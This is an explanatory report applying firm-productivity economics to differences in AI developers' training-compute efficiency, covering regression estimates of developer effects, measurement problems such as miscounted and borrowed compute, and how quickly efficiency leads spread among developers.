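Firms also forget. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost almost 40 percent of its know-how every year, perhaps because workers left. Forgetting erases an old head start even faster, but it favours a firm that makes more than its rivals every year. If 40 percent of know-how disappears annually, the stock settles at about two and a half years' worth of output, so a firm that always makes ten times as much as its rival will have ten times as much recent experience.

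Little of this experience reaches other producers. During the Second World War, several American shipyards built about 4,000 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel. A yard's experience with one design helped it build that design faster. Its experience with other designs helped about 60 percent as much, and experience at other yards helped only 5 to 10 percent as much.

Whether know-how spreads to rivals depends partly on where it is kept. In the car plant, defects per vehicle fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks. A second shift then started without that practice, yet it began with fewer defects than the first shift was making at the time. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of what workers learned had quickly become part of the plant's equipment and procedures. A rival would have gained little of it by hiring away a few workers. In the Indian mills, by contrast, much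 depended on one manager.

### Better staff, data and equipment

Some of the measured gap comes from differences in workers' skills that the usual records miss. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, measured this using detailed records on workers in eight Danish industries. Accounting for workers' characteristics and the wage bill reduced the average 90–10 ratio from 3.27 to 2.68, which is about a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

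Newer machines can be better in ways their price doesn't show. Plutarchos Sakellaris and Daniel Wilson estimated from American plants' investment records that each year's new equipment was 8 to 17 percent more effective than the previous year's, though Syverson notes that other methods give about 5 percent. Suppose one plant's machines are five years newer than another's. If capital has an exponent of 0.2 in the production function, as it did for the saw-blade plants, the plant with the newer machines will have 5 to 17 percent higher TFP. That gap is about the size of the Indian management effect, and it can last as long as the older machines do.

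Firms also gain from better data, provided they use them. Thomas Hubbard found that computers on board lorries raised the share of time the lorries were in use, because dispatchers could see where each one was and whether it was loaded. But some owners get more out of the same technology than others. American multinationals operating in Europe were more productive than their European counterparts, mainly because they made better use of information technology. Researchers traced this difference to how the firms managed their staff.

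### Practices that work only together

A firm that copies one good practice may get nothing from it because the practice depends on others. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson 2012) describes a study of 36 very similar steel finishing lines by Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi. The researchers controlled for more than 25 features of the technology and compared four ways of managing workers. The traditional way used few or none of the newer practices, while the most advanced combined incentive pay, teamwork, careful hiring, job security, flexible jobs, training and regular communication. Productivity rose with the number of practices used, and the three other groups were 1.4, 3.2 and 6.7 percent more productive than the traditional lines. The practices had a significant effect only when used in bundles.

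All the lines with the complete set were new, so the researchers never saw an old line adopt it. But a study of car assembly plants in 16 countries supports the same conclusion. Equipment, scale and product design explained 48 percent of the variation in labour productivity. Adding three groups of management practices to the analysis raised this to 54 percent, and allowing for the practices reinforcing each other raised it to 65 percent.

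Copying practices that work only as a set is risky. Suppose a firm copies ten such practices and has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right (the numbers are invented). It will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time. Otherwise, its managers will see costs and no benefit, and may reasonably decide that the practices don't suit the firm. Something like this may have happened in India. The control plants, which had adopted only a few of the practices, later lost 66 percent of their gains in practice scores, while the treatment plants lost 40 percent. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a partial set is less stable, but warn that the sample is so small that chance could explain the difference.

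### Tacit knowledge and trust

Some know-how is tacit, meaning people have it but can't fully write it down. Sidney Winter, an economist who studied how firms keep and pass on skills, compared it to baking. A cake recipe can include every step, but a beginner will learn faster beside an experienced cook.

Gibbons and Henderson list four reasons why a good practice may not spread. Managers may not know that they are behind, may know it but not know what to do, may know what to do but have little reason to do it, or may try hard and still fail to change their organization. Gibbons and Henderson are most interested in the last reason, because the other three can't explain a case like Toyota. More than 300 books and 3,000 articles have described Toyota and its management, but for years other car companies still had great difficulty copying the company.

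They argue that gaps last because many practices rest on what economists call relational contracts, shared understandings that no court could enforce. Workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord when they see a problem, and if the supervisor can't fix it quickly, the whole line may stop, at great expense. A competitor could easily install the same cord, but its workers won't pull it unless they believe nobody will punish them for stopping the line.

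A simple model shows when a company will keep a promise like this. Each year it can keep the promise and earn C. Or it can break the promise and earn a larger amount, D, once, after which the workers stop cooperating and it earns a smaller amount, P, every year. If r is the rate at which the company discounts future profits, keeping the promise pays when:

r < (C − P) ÷ (D − C)

If C is $10 million, D is $16 million and P is $7 million, the right-hand side is 0.5. A company that values a dollar next year at more than about 67 cents today will keep its promise, and a less patient one will break it. So two companies with the same machines and rulebook can differ in productivity because one is more patient.

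Differences can also arise by chance. In a model by Sylvain Chassang, a manager has to discover which of a worker's actions are productive. This sometimes means penalizing a worker who made an honest effort but had bad luck, so once the manager knows one action that works reasonably well, it may not be worth looking for a better one. Firms that started out identical can therefore settle permanently on different methods.

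The closest case to an AI developer is probably drug research, where a company must also choose among many expensive experiments. In the 1980s Merck and some of its competitors began to encourage their scientists to publish and attend conferences almost as academics do, while still expecting them to help find drugs. Nobody could specify the right balance between academic work and drug discovery in a contract. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn measured how far firms encouraged publication and whether one person controlled the research budget. Adding these two measures to their statistical model raised the share of variation in research productivity it explained from 49 to 66 percent. The approach spread slowly, even though people in the industry widely agreed that it worked.

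The evidence for trust is weaker than the evidence for management consulting, because Gibbons and Henderson infer relational contracts from case studies of firms that chose their own practices.

### What closes the gaps

Competition narrows gaps, as the studies of concrete and other manufacturing industries showed, partly because the weakest firms close. In one group of British factories, the 90–10 ratio for TFP was about 4.4 in 1982. Among those still open five years later it was about 2.2, but by 1991 it had fallen only to 1.9.

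Unproductive firms can also be slow to go out of business. In India, competition had not driven out the badly run mills, and Bloom and colleagues think that limits on managers' time held back the firms that might have taken those mills' customers. Opening a market may not narrow the gaps much either. After Colombia reformed its trade, labour and financial rules, productivity differences between its factories grew and lasted longer.

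Methods seem to spread more directly when staff move between firms. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each county that won a very large new plant with the runner-up, which is a fair comparison because either might have won. Management improved at existing plants in the winning counties, but only in industries that often exchanged managers with the newcomer's industry. If being nearby were enough for firms to learn, it shouldn't have mattered whether managers moved.

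Firms sometimes copy without hiring anyone, but the effect is usually small. Between 2011 and 2017 the control firms in India added about 2.6 percent of the practices they could have added, mostly by copying firms outside the experiment. Other studies found stronger spillovers between neighbours that use similar technology. Enrico Moretti found that American plants were more productive in cities where other industries employed more people with some college education, and that the effect was larger between industries with more similar technologies.

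### How a gap can survive when everyone wants to close it

In a competitive industry one might expect the best firm to take over the whole market. Syverson uses a simple model to show why this needn't happen. A firm's profit is:

profit = R(A, L) − wL − f

R is the firm's revenue, which depends on its productivity A and number of workers L; w is the wage; and f is a fixed cost. A new firm pays to enter the industry and only then learns its productivity. If its productivity is too low to cover the fixed cost, it leaves. New firms keep entering until their expected profit just covers the entry cost.

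The firms that remain differ in productivity, and all are productive enough to at least break even. The most productive grow larger than the rest, but each extra unit costs them more to make or sells for less, so they stop expanding before they have taken every customer. Less productive firms can survive by serving the customers who are left.

The model has a large gap of its own, since firms in it can't improve. Adding imitation doesn't necessarily remove the difference, provided the leader keeps improving too. Suppose that a leader loses a fixed share of its lead to imitators every year and adds something new:

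lead next year = ρ × lead this year + g

As before, the lead is in logarithms and ρ is the share of it that remains after a year. The yearly gain g is the leader's new advantage before anyone copies it. The lead settles where gains and losses balance, at g ÷ (1 − ρ). If imitators remove 40 percent of the lead each year and the leader's new methods add another 20 percent to its productivity, the leader will end up about 1.6 times as productive as its rivals. If they remove 60 percent a year, it will end up about 1.35 times as productive. The gap stays open even if rivals copy as fast as they can and each advantage is short-lived.

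Rivals may also rationally choose to wait. Switching methods usually disrupts production for a while, and a firm that earns a lot on each unit loses more during the changeover. Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz used this to explain why firms with little competition are slower to adopt better methods. Such a firm can want to catch up and still have good reason to delay the switch year after year.

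### What to expect among AI developers

These explanations make different, and sometimes conflicting, predictions about AI developers' efficiency. For example, publishing a method should do little to close a gap if tacit know-how matters most, but a lot if imitation is easy.

| Cause or force | What to expect among AI developers if it matters |
|---|---|
| Management practices | A developer's lead appears across most of its models, and changes when the people running its research do |
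| Learning by doing | Developers that have recently trained more large models are more efficient, and a long break erodes their lead |
| Staff, data and equipment | Gaps shrink between developers with similar staff and data; newer chips cut time and cost but add little capability per FLOP |
| Complementary practices | Copying one of the leader's techniques brings little, and copying the whole recipe brings much more |
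| Tacit know-how | Gaps outlast the publication of methods |
| Trust inside the firm | Efficiency falls after a takeover or a bitter dispute with staff, even if the code and chips stay the same |
| Staff mobility | Gaps close after rivals hire the leader's researchers |
| Imitation and spillovers | Gaps close soon after a method is public, without any hiring |
| Competition and exit | The least efficient developers close or stop training large models, unless someone else covers their losses |

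## Estimating efficiency gaps from released models

To test predictions like these, researchers need to know how efficient each AI developer is. Developers disclose little about their training runs, but many publish their finished models, and anyone can give those models the same exam. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used exam scores to estimate developers' efficiency, roughly as economists have done for factories. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' training compute, then estimated how much of the remaining difference in scores was associated with the developer.

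### Scores, compute and what is left over

The exam is MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, most with ten possible answers. A model that guesses gets about 10 percent right, so Mertens and colleagues rescaled the scores to make guessing worth zero. For example, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the Chinese company's model answered 75.9 percent of the questions correctly, which gives a rescaled score of (75.9 − 10) ÷ 90, or 73.2 percent.

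Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. It covered only models that anyone can download, so the researchers added scores for 87 others, including closed ones, from the group that wrote the exam. They calculated compute with the usual approximation, 6 × parameters × training tokens, and collected the token counts by hand from papers and developers' web pages. For 16 models, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai instead.

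They then fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = β0 + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds are useful because a score can't go above 100 percent, so the same improvement adds fewer points near the top of the scale. The estimate of β is 0.789, so a model trained with ten times as much compute has log-odds 0.789 higher. That would lift a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent, but a score of 80 percent only to about 90 percent.

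The period effect represents shared algorithmic progress and has one value for each of three release periods. The developer effect is the same for every model from one company. Mertens and colleagues estimated it separately for ten developers and grouped the rest into three categories by model size, with the small developers as the reference. The model effect is the residual, so, like TFP, it also includes any errors in the data.

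### The compute factor

A developer effect of 1.4 log-odds means little to a regulator. It becomes useful once we ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log10(M) to the log-odds, so M has to satisfy:

β × log10(M) = developer effect

which gives:

M = 10^(developer effect ÷ β)

Microsoft's developer effect of 1.407 is 1.78 times the effect of a tenfold increase in compute (0.789). The compute factor M is therefore 10^1.78, or about 61, so on this estimate a small developer would need about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, which gives a compute factor of only 2.3.

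| Developer | Developer effect (standard error) | Compute factor over small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 |
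| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 |

For compute thresholds, the differences among these ten matter more than their lead over small developers, because small developers rarely train models near a threshold. Nvidia's factor is about 27 times DeepSeek's.

Several of these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's effect is 0.740 with a standard error of 0.663, so the 95 percent interval runs from −0.56 to 2.04, which corresponds to a compute factor between a fifth and nearly 400. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek can't be statistically distinguished from the small developers, and Meta's effect falls just short of the usual cut-off for significance. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder has said that the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its peers but cannot see their data.

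The small standard errors at the top of the table probably understate the uncertainty in the company effects. Mertens and colleagues grouped models by developer when they calculated these errors, and their equation also gives each of the ten companies its own effect. Together, these choices remove the scatter among a company's own models from the calculation. Microsoft's standard error of 0.086, for example, mostly reflects uncertainty about the slope and the reference group.

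### Spread, drift and scale

After removing the developer effects, Mertens and colleagues still found a large spread among the models of the ten main developers. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. For two models with the same training compute, this is roughly the difference between scoring 30 percent and 60 percent. If most of this spread is real, a company's average efficiency is a poor predictor of its next model's efficiency. But the spread also reflects specialised models, lucky training runs and wrong compute figures, so 41 is best read as an upper limit on the real gap.

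Shared progress was a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so this would be a doubling every six or seven months, somewhat faster than the nine months in earlier research. Oddly, the whole gain came early and then progress stopped for most of a year, with a period effect of 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last. Methods almost certainly kept improving, so the developer and model effects probably include some of the later progress.

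At the frontier, compute mattered most. Mertens and colleagues estimated that scale accounted for 77 percent of the score of the first period's best model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 percent of the score of the last period's best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, and that increase alone could account for the whole improvement in score.

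This result supports compute thresholds, but less than it might seem to. It explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023. A tenfold difference between two companies in the same month is small next to a 5,000-fold increase, but it is as large as the gap between the European threshold and the American ones.

Efficiency made much more difference to small models. Google's Flan-UL2 needed about 10^23.1 FLOP to score 16.6 percent on the exam. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18 percent with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction in compute.

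### What could be wrong with these numbers

#### Guessed and miscounted compute

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, while Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times less. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do just under 10^15 operations a second, so even the largest cluster, running continuously at peak speed for 165 days, would have done about 1.4 × 10^27. The smallest cluster, running for 90 days at a third of peak speed, would have done about 10^26. So the study's figure is probably too high and Epoch AI's listed figure too low.

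The study's main conclusion about the frontier can still hold. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, compute rose about 80-fold from Llama 2 70B, and at the study's slope that increase accounts for about 60 percent of the improvement in log-odds. If GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the increase in compute accounts for all of the improvement.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, and its compute figure is wrong in a more instructive way. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the shortcut gives:

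6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the study's figure (10^25.8). The study therefore overstates DeepSeek-V3's training compute by a factor of 18 and understates its efficiency by the same factor. DeepSeek-V3 actually used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which at the study's slope explains barely a quarter of its lead. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data.

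It also casts doubt on DeepSeek's place at the bottom of the table. If the same error applied to all of DeepSeek's models, its compute factor would be around 40 instead of 2.3. The error may well be smaller for its other models, but it could affect any developer that relies on mixture-of-experts models.

#### The slope for large models

The compute factor depends heavily on β, because its exponent is the developer effect divided by β. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the larger half of the main developers' models, β fell from 0.789 to 0.467, which raises the compute factor for a developer effect of 0.5 log-odds from 4.3 to 11.8. If we keep Microsoft's effect at 1.407 and move the original β up or down by its standard error of 0.192, Microsoft's compute factor ranges from 27 to 227.

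Large models may really gain less from extra compute, in which case a given lead corresponds to more FLOP at that scale. But random errors in the compute figures also flatten the estimated slope of capability against compute, and compute is hardest to estimate for large models. Both effects are probably present, and the errors make every compute factor too big.

The regression on large models also gives some absurd results. Nvidia, the reference developer, came first in the full sample, but here all nine other developers beat it by at least 2 log-odds. The compute factor formula then implies that Meta is 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, and xAI more than a million times. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia has only a few models in that half of the sample, and at least one did badly for its size. The ranking of developers evidently depends a lot on which of their models are in the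 data.

#### Missing reasoning models

The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering, which the study had no data on. Adding them back left the breakdown of score differences unchanged, but progress at the frontier then appeared less dependent on scale.

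That is a serious omission for anyone applying the results now, because leading developers train most of their models this way. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer could match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on the new techniques. Until other companies learned how to do this, OpenAI may have had a tenfold advantage that the regression would have missed.

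#### One exam

The gaps depend on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and problem-solving, shared progress is 7.5-fold and the 90–10 spread among models is 41. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, shared progress is 11-fold and the spread is 186. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers focused specifically on mathematics.

Distillation produces the same pattern. Developers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 49.1 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. Judging by the mathematics test alone, the small model's developer would seem to have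 an enormous efficiency advantage.

#### Other people's compute

The Qwen example also raises the problem of borrowed compute. A model that learns from a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute that went into the stronger model, but the shortcut formula counts only the compute used to train the new model. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into it. These two companies have the highest compute factors in the table, so borrowed compute could explain a good part of their lead. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an R1 model.

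Ignoring borrowed compute is an error if the aim is to find out who has the best algorithms. The borrower's advantage is real, however, for predicting a model's capability from its reported compute, because the report may also leave out the borrowed compute. The European rule on counting the compute of a distilled model's larger parent would remove some of the gap, but the American state laws have no such rule.

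### Other estimates

The cleanest comparisons take two models with similar scores and known compute, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 75.9 and 73.3 percent on MMLU-Pro. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided Meta's 30.84 million hours of chip time by DeepSeek's 2.788 million and got a gap of about 11. They call this measure compute-equivalent gain, which is the same idea as a compute factor, and warn that the two companies used different chips and training data. FLOP totals give almost the same ratio, since Epoch AI puts the Llama model at 3.8 × 10^25 and DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24.

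Part of this gap arises because DeepSeek released its model five months later. If the field doubles its efficiency every nine months, five months of progress accounts for a factor of about 1.5, leaving a seven- or eightfold gap between the companies. In the regression, however, Meta is twice as efficient as DeepSeek. The direct comparison is more trustworthy because it relies on published figures for both models and counts only the parameters DeepSeek's model actually used.

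Errors in Epoch AI's compute estimates give another rough measure of how much efficiency varies among developers. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores, based on how much compute models with known training runs needed to score as well. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2, for example, used about 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained on 4.6 times as much. These errors probably understate the variation in efficiency, because Epoch AI had already excluded models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family.

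The same method makes it hard to measure the efficiency of closed developers. If researchers assume that a closed model needed about as much compute as others with the same score, they have already assumed that its developer is about as efficient as other developers, so their estimates can't show whether it is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Epoch AI also thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, although xAI has one of the higher compute factors in the regression.

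Inside a company, engineers can measure efficiency much better, because they can train the same model twice and change one thing. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a common way of doing this. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers first train a baseline recipe at several sizes and fit a curve to its loss:

baseline loss = a × compute^b + c

Here c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative. When a new recipe reaches some loss L, they work out how much compute the baseline would have needed to get there, and divide by the compute the new recipe used:

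compute efficiency = ((L − c) ÷ a)^(1/b) ÷ compute used

Suppose b is −0.15 (an invented value) and the new recipe cuts the removable part of the loss by 20 percent. The baseline would have needed about 4.4 times as much compute (0.8^(1/−0.15)) to do as well.

Companies have begun to publish figures comparing their new models' efficiency with that of their earlier ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) announced that a new recipe could match the company's earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reports an improvement of about 2.5 times over the company's previous model. These figures show a gap between companies only if rivals already had similar recipes. In that case, Meta would have been about ten times less efficient than those rivals when it trained Maverick.

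*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the American start-up Magic, compares the company's own models with four open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia by measuring how well each predicts text that none of them should have seen before. On private computer code, a Magic model trained with around 10^23 FLOP did as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which by Magic's fitted curve used 48 times as much compute. Across code, research papers and worked mathematics problems, Magic's compute advantage over the four models ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold.

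The comparison's strengths are that every model was tested on the same text and that the open models' compute is reasonably well known. But Magic chose the tests, and it built its training data around code and AI research while giving less weight to subjects such as sport and local news. Even among research papers, its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold in computer science and 21-fold in mathematics. Predicting text well is also only loosely related to performing tasks well. A tenfold lead over open models in Magic's chosen subjects seems plausible, but it is less clear that Magic would have the same lead over Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose base models it couldn't test.

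A compute factor can also change with the scale of training. Sanderson and colleagues tested several known techniques on two sizes of a small language model. Some helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Others made the smaller model worse and matched the baseline only at the larger size. The best-known technique of the second type is the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of the original experiments, switching to it from its predecessors was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute, though older designs did better on very small models. A developer's advantage at 10^22 FLOP may therefore be quite different at 10^26, where the laws apply, and a single figure for a whole company doesn't show this.

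Developers' published prices would be a misleading measure of efficiency gaps, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains. It reports that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, much faster than training has become more efficient. Some of this drop comes from cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and distillation into smaller models that cost less to run.

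The comparisons with known compute suggest that serious developers differ in efficiency by a factor of between two and ten at any one time. A specialist may have a larger advantage in the subjects it focuses on. The factors of around 60 in the regression are probably largely due to small models, borrowed compute and the shape of one exam.

### Why a factor of 61 and a ratio of 1.92 are on different scales

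Syverson's 90–10 ratio of 1.92 for American plants is a ratio of outputs, while Microsoft's 61 is a ratio of inputs. With diminishing returns, the same advantage looks much larger when measured in inputs, so the two figures don't show that AI developers differ thirty times as much as factories.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose capability depends on compute C and a developer's productivity A in this way:

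capability = A × C^α

With α below 1, each doubling of compute adds less than a doubling of capability. Let developer 1 be r times as productive as developer 2, so A1 = r × A2. For developer 2 to match developer 1, we need A2 × C2^α = A1 × C1^α. Rearranging:

compute factor = C2 ÷ C1 = r^(1/α)

If α is 0.2, the exponent is 5, so a productivity ratio of 1.92 becomes 1.92^5, or about 26. Microsoft's 61 converts back to a productivity ratio of 61^0.2, or about 2.3.

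| Comparison | Productivity ratio if α = 0.2 | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| US plants in 1977, 90th percentile to 10th | 1.92 | 26 |
| Microsoft to small developers, in the regression | 2.3 | 61 |
| Models at the 90th percentile to the 10th, after developer effects | 2.1 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.1 405B | 1.6 | 11 |
| Typical error when researchers infer compute from scores | 1.2 | 2.2 |

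On this scale, AI developers appear to differ about as much as factories do, or less. The scale also changes the earlier comparison with growth in training runs. A 1.92-fold difference in compute factors would equal about six months of growth, but the same difference in productivity equals more than two years if α is 0.2.

The α of 0.2 is illustrative, but it matches the study's regression for large models if we measure capability by the odds of a correct answer. The regression then has the same form as this model, and the odds grow with compute raised to the power β ÷ 2.3, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. That power is 0.20 for large models, where β is 0.467, and 0.34 for the whole sample. A ratio of 1.92 would translate into a compute factor of only about 7 with an α of 0.34, but nearly 700 with an α of 0.1.

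The productivity ratio also depends on how we measure capability. Squaring our measure would change the ratio from 1.92 to 3.7 and α from 0.2 to 0.4. The compute factor would still be 26, because it depends only on how much compute each developer needs to reach the same capability. The compute factor is the right number for a law that sets its threshold in FLOP, but we can't calculate it from the factory statistics without α, which nobody has measured for the abilities lawmakers worry about.

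## How long an AI developer's efficiency lead lasts

A threshold can work better when rivals copy a developer's lead within months than when the lead lasts for years. The regression by Mertens and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because it estimates one effect per developer for the whole period from October 2022 to March 2025. Suppose one developer is nine times as efficient as the small developers in the first half of that period and no more efficient than them in the second half, while another is three times as efficient throughout. If both release models at a steady pace, both get a compute factor of about 3, because the regression averages logarithms.

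Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let the developer effects change over time. The sample has 122 models from the ten main developers, or about four per developer in each release period, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI apparently have three or fewer each in total. If a developer pulled ahead halfway through the period studied, the change was counted in its model effects. Mertens and colleagues suspect from the size of the developer effects that methods spread more slowly than people often assume. But a series of short-lived advantages would give a developer the same large average as a method it kept secret permanently.

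### What a tenfold lead is worth in time

One way to judge a lead is to ask how long the rest of the field would need to reach the leader's present efficiency:

time to catch up = ln(lead) ÷ ln(field's yearly gain)

If the field's efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and a tenfold lead equals 2.5 years of shared progress. If shared progress is faster, the lead is shorter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows fourfold to eightfold a year, based on the relationship between models' capabilities and their training compute.

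| Estimate of shared progress | Yearly gain | Threefold lead | Tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every nine months | 2.5 times | 14 months | 30 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, 7.5-fold in about 19 months | 3.6 times | 10 months | 22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, low estimate | 4 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high estimate | 8 times | 6 months | 13 months |

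The table understates the uncertainty. One of the fourfold estimates has a 95 percent interval from 1 to 10, so a tenfold lead could last only a year or never be made up.

These times also assume that the leader stands still. If the leader gets 2.5 times more efficient each year too, then after 2.5 years its rivals will have reached its old efficiency, but it will again be ten times ahead. The general formula subtracts the leader's progress from the rivals':

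time to catch up = ln(lead) ÷ (ln(rivals' yearly gain) − ln(leader's yearly gain))

If rivals' efficiency improves fourfold a year and the leader's improves 2.5-fold, the rivals need about five years to close a tenfold gap. If both improve at the same rate, the gap never closes. How long a lead lasts therefore depends mostly on whether rivals copy the leader's methods faster than the leader finds new ones.

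### DeepSeek's methods and how fast they spread

DeepSeek is the best case for studying copying because it published both its models and a detailed account of how it trained them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took roughly a tenth as much compute to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Sanderson and colleagues credit three techniques in particular: a mixture-of-experts design, a compressed form of attention (how a model relates words to each other), and lower-precision arithmetic where this does little harm to the model's performance. DeepSeek also had to use Nvidia's H800 chips, which are inferior to the H100s that Meta used.

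DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of R1's May 2025 version at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the training done after V3 added perhaps a fifth to V3's total. OpenAI had not published its method, so DeepSeek seems to have worked out on its own how to train a comparable model.

Other companies then caught up with DeepSeek. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, makes it possible to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute:

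| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
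| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

For scale, GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5. Within two months of R1's May version, an Alibaba model scored higher than it with about a fifth more compute, and within six months a Moonshot model did so with almost the same compute. Each score is uncertain by several points, and most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, so the order of the models means little. But the table gives no sign that DeepSeek kept a large advantage over its Chinese rivals for as long as a year.

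Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that several Chinese companies with top-scoring models had started building them only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took six months to get close to the best open models.

Meta may have been slower. It released Llama 4 Maverick four months after DeepSeek-V3 came out, but Meta's recipe for matching Maverick with a tenth of the compute came only in April 2026. If most of that improvement was catching up, Meta took about 16 months to adopt published methods, despite having far more money and chips than DeepSeek. Meta hasn't said how much of the improvement was new.

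### How far open models trail closed ones

DeepSeek published its training methods, so its case can't show how fast secret methods spread. A rough guide is how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones.

In Epoch AI's most recent comparison, from October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, according to its *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across all kinds of task, Epoch AI's average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch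 AI.

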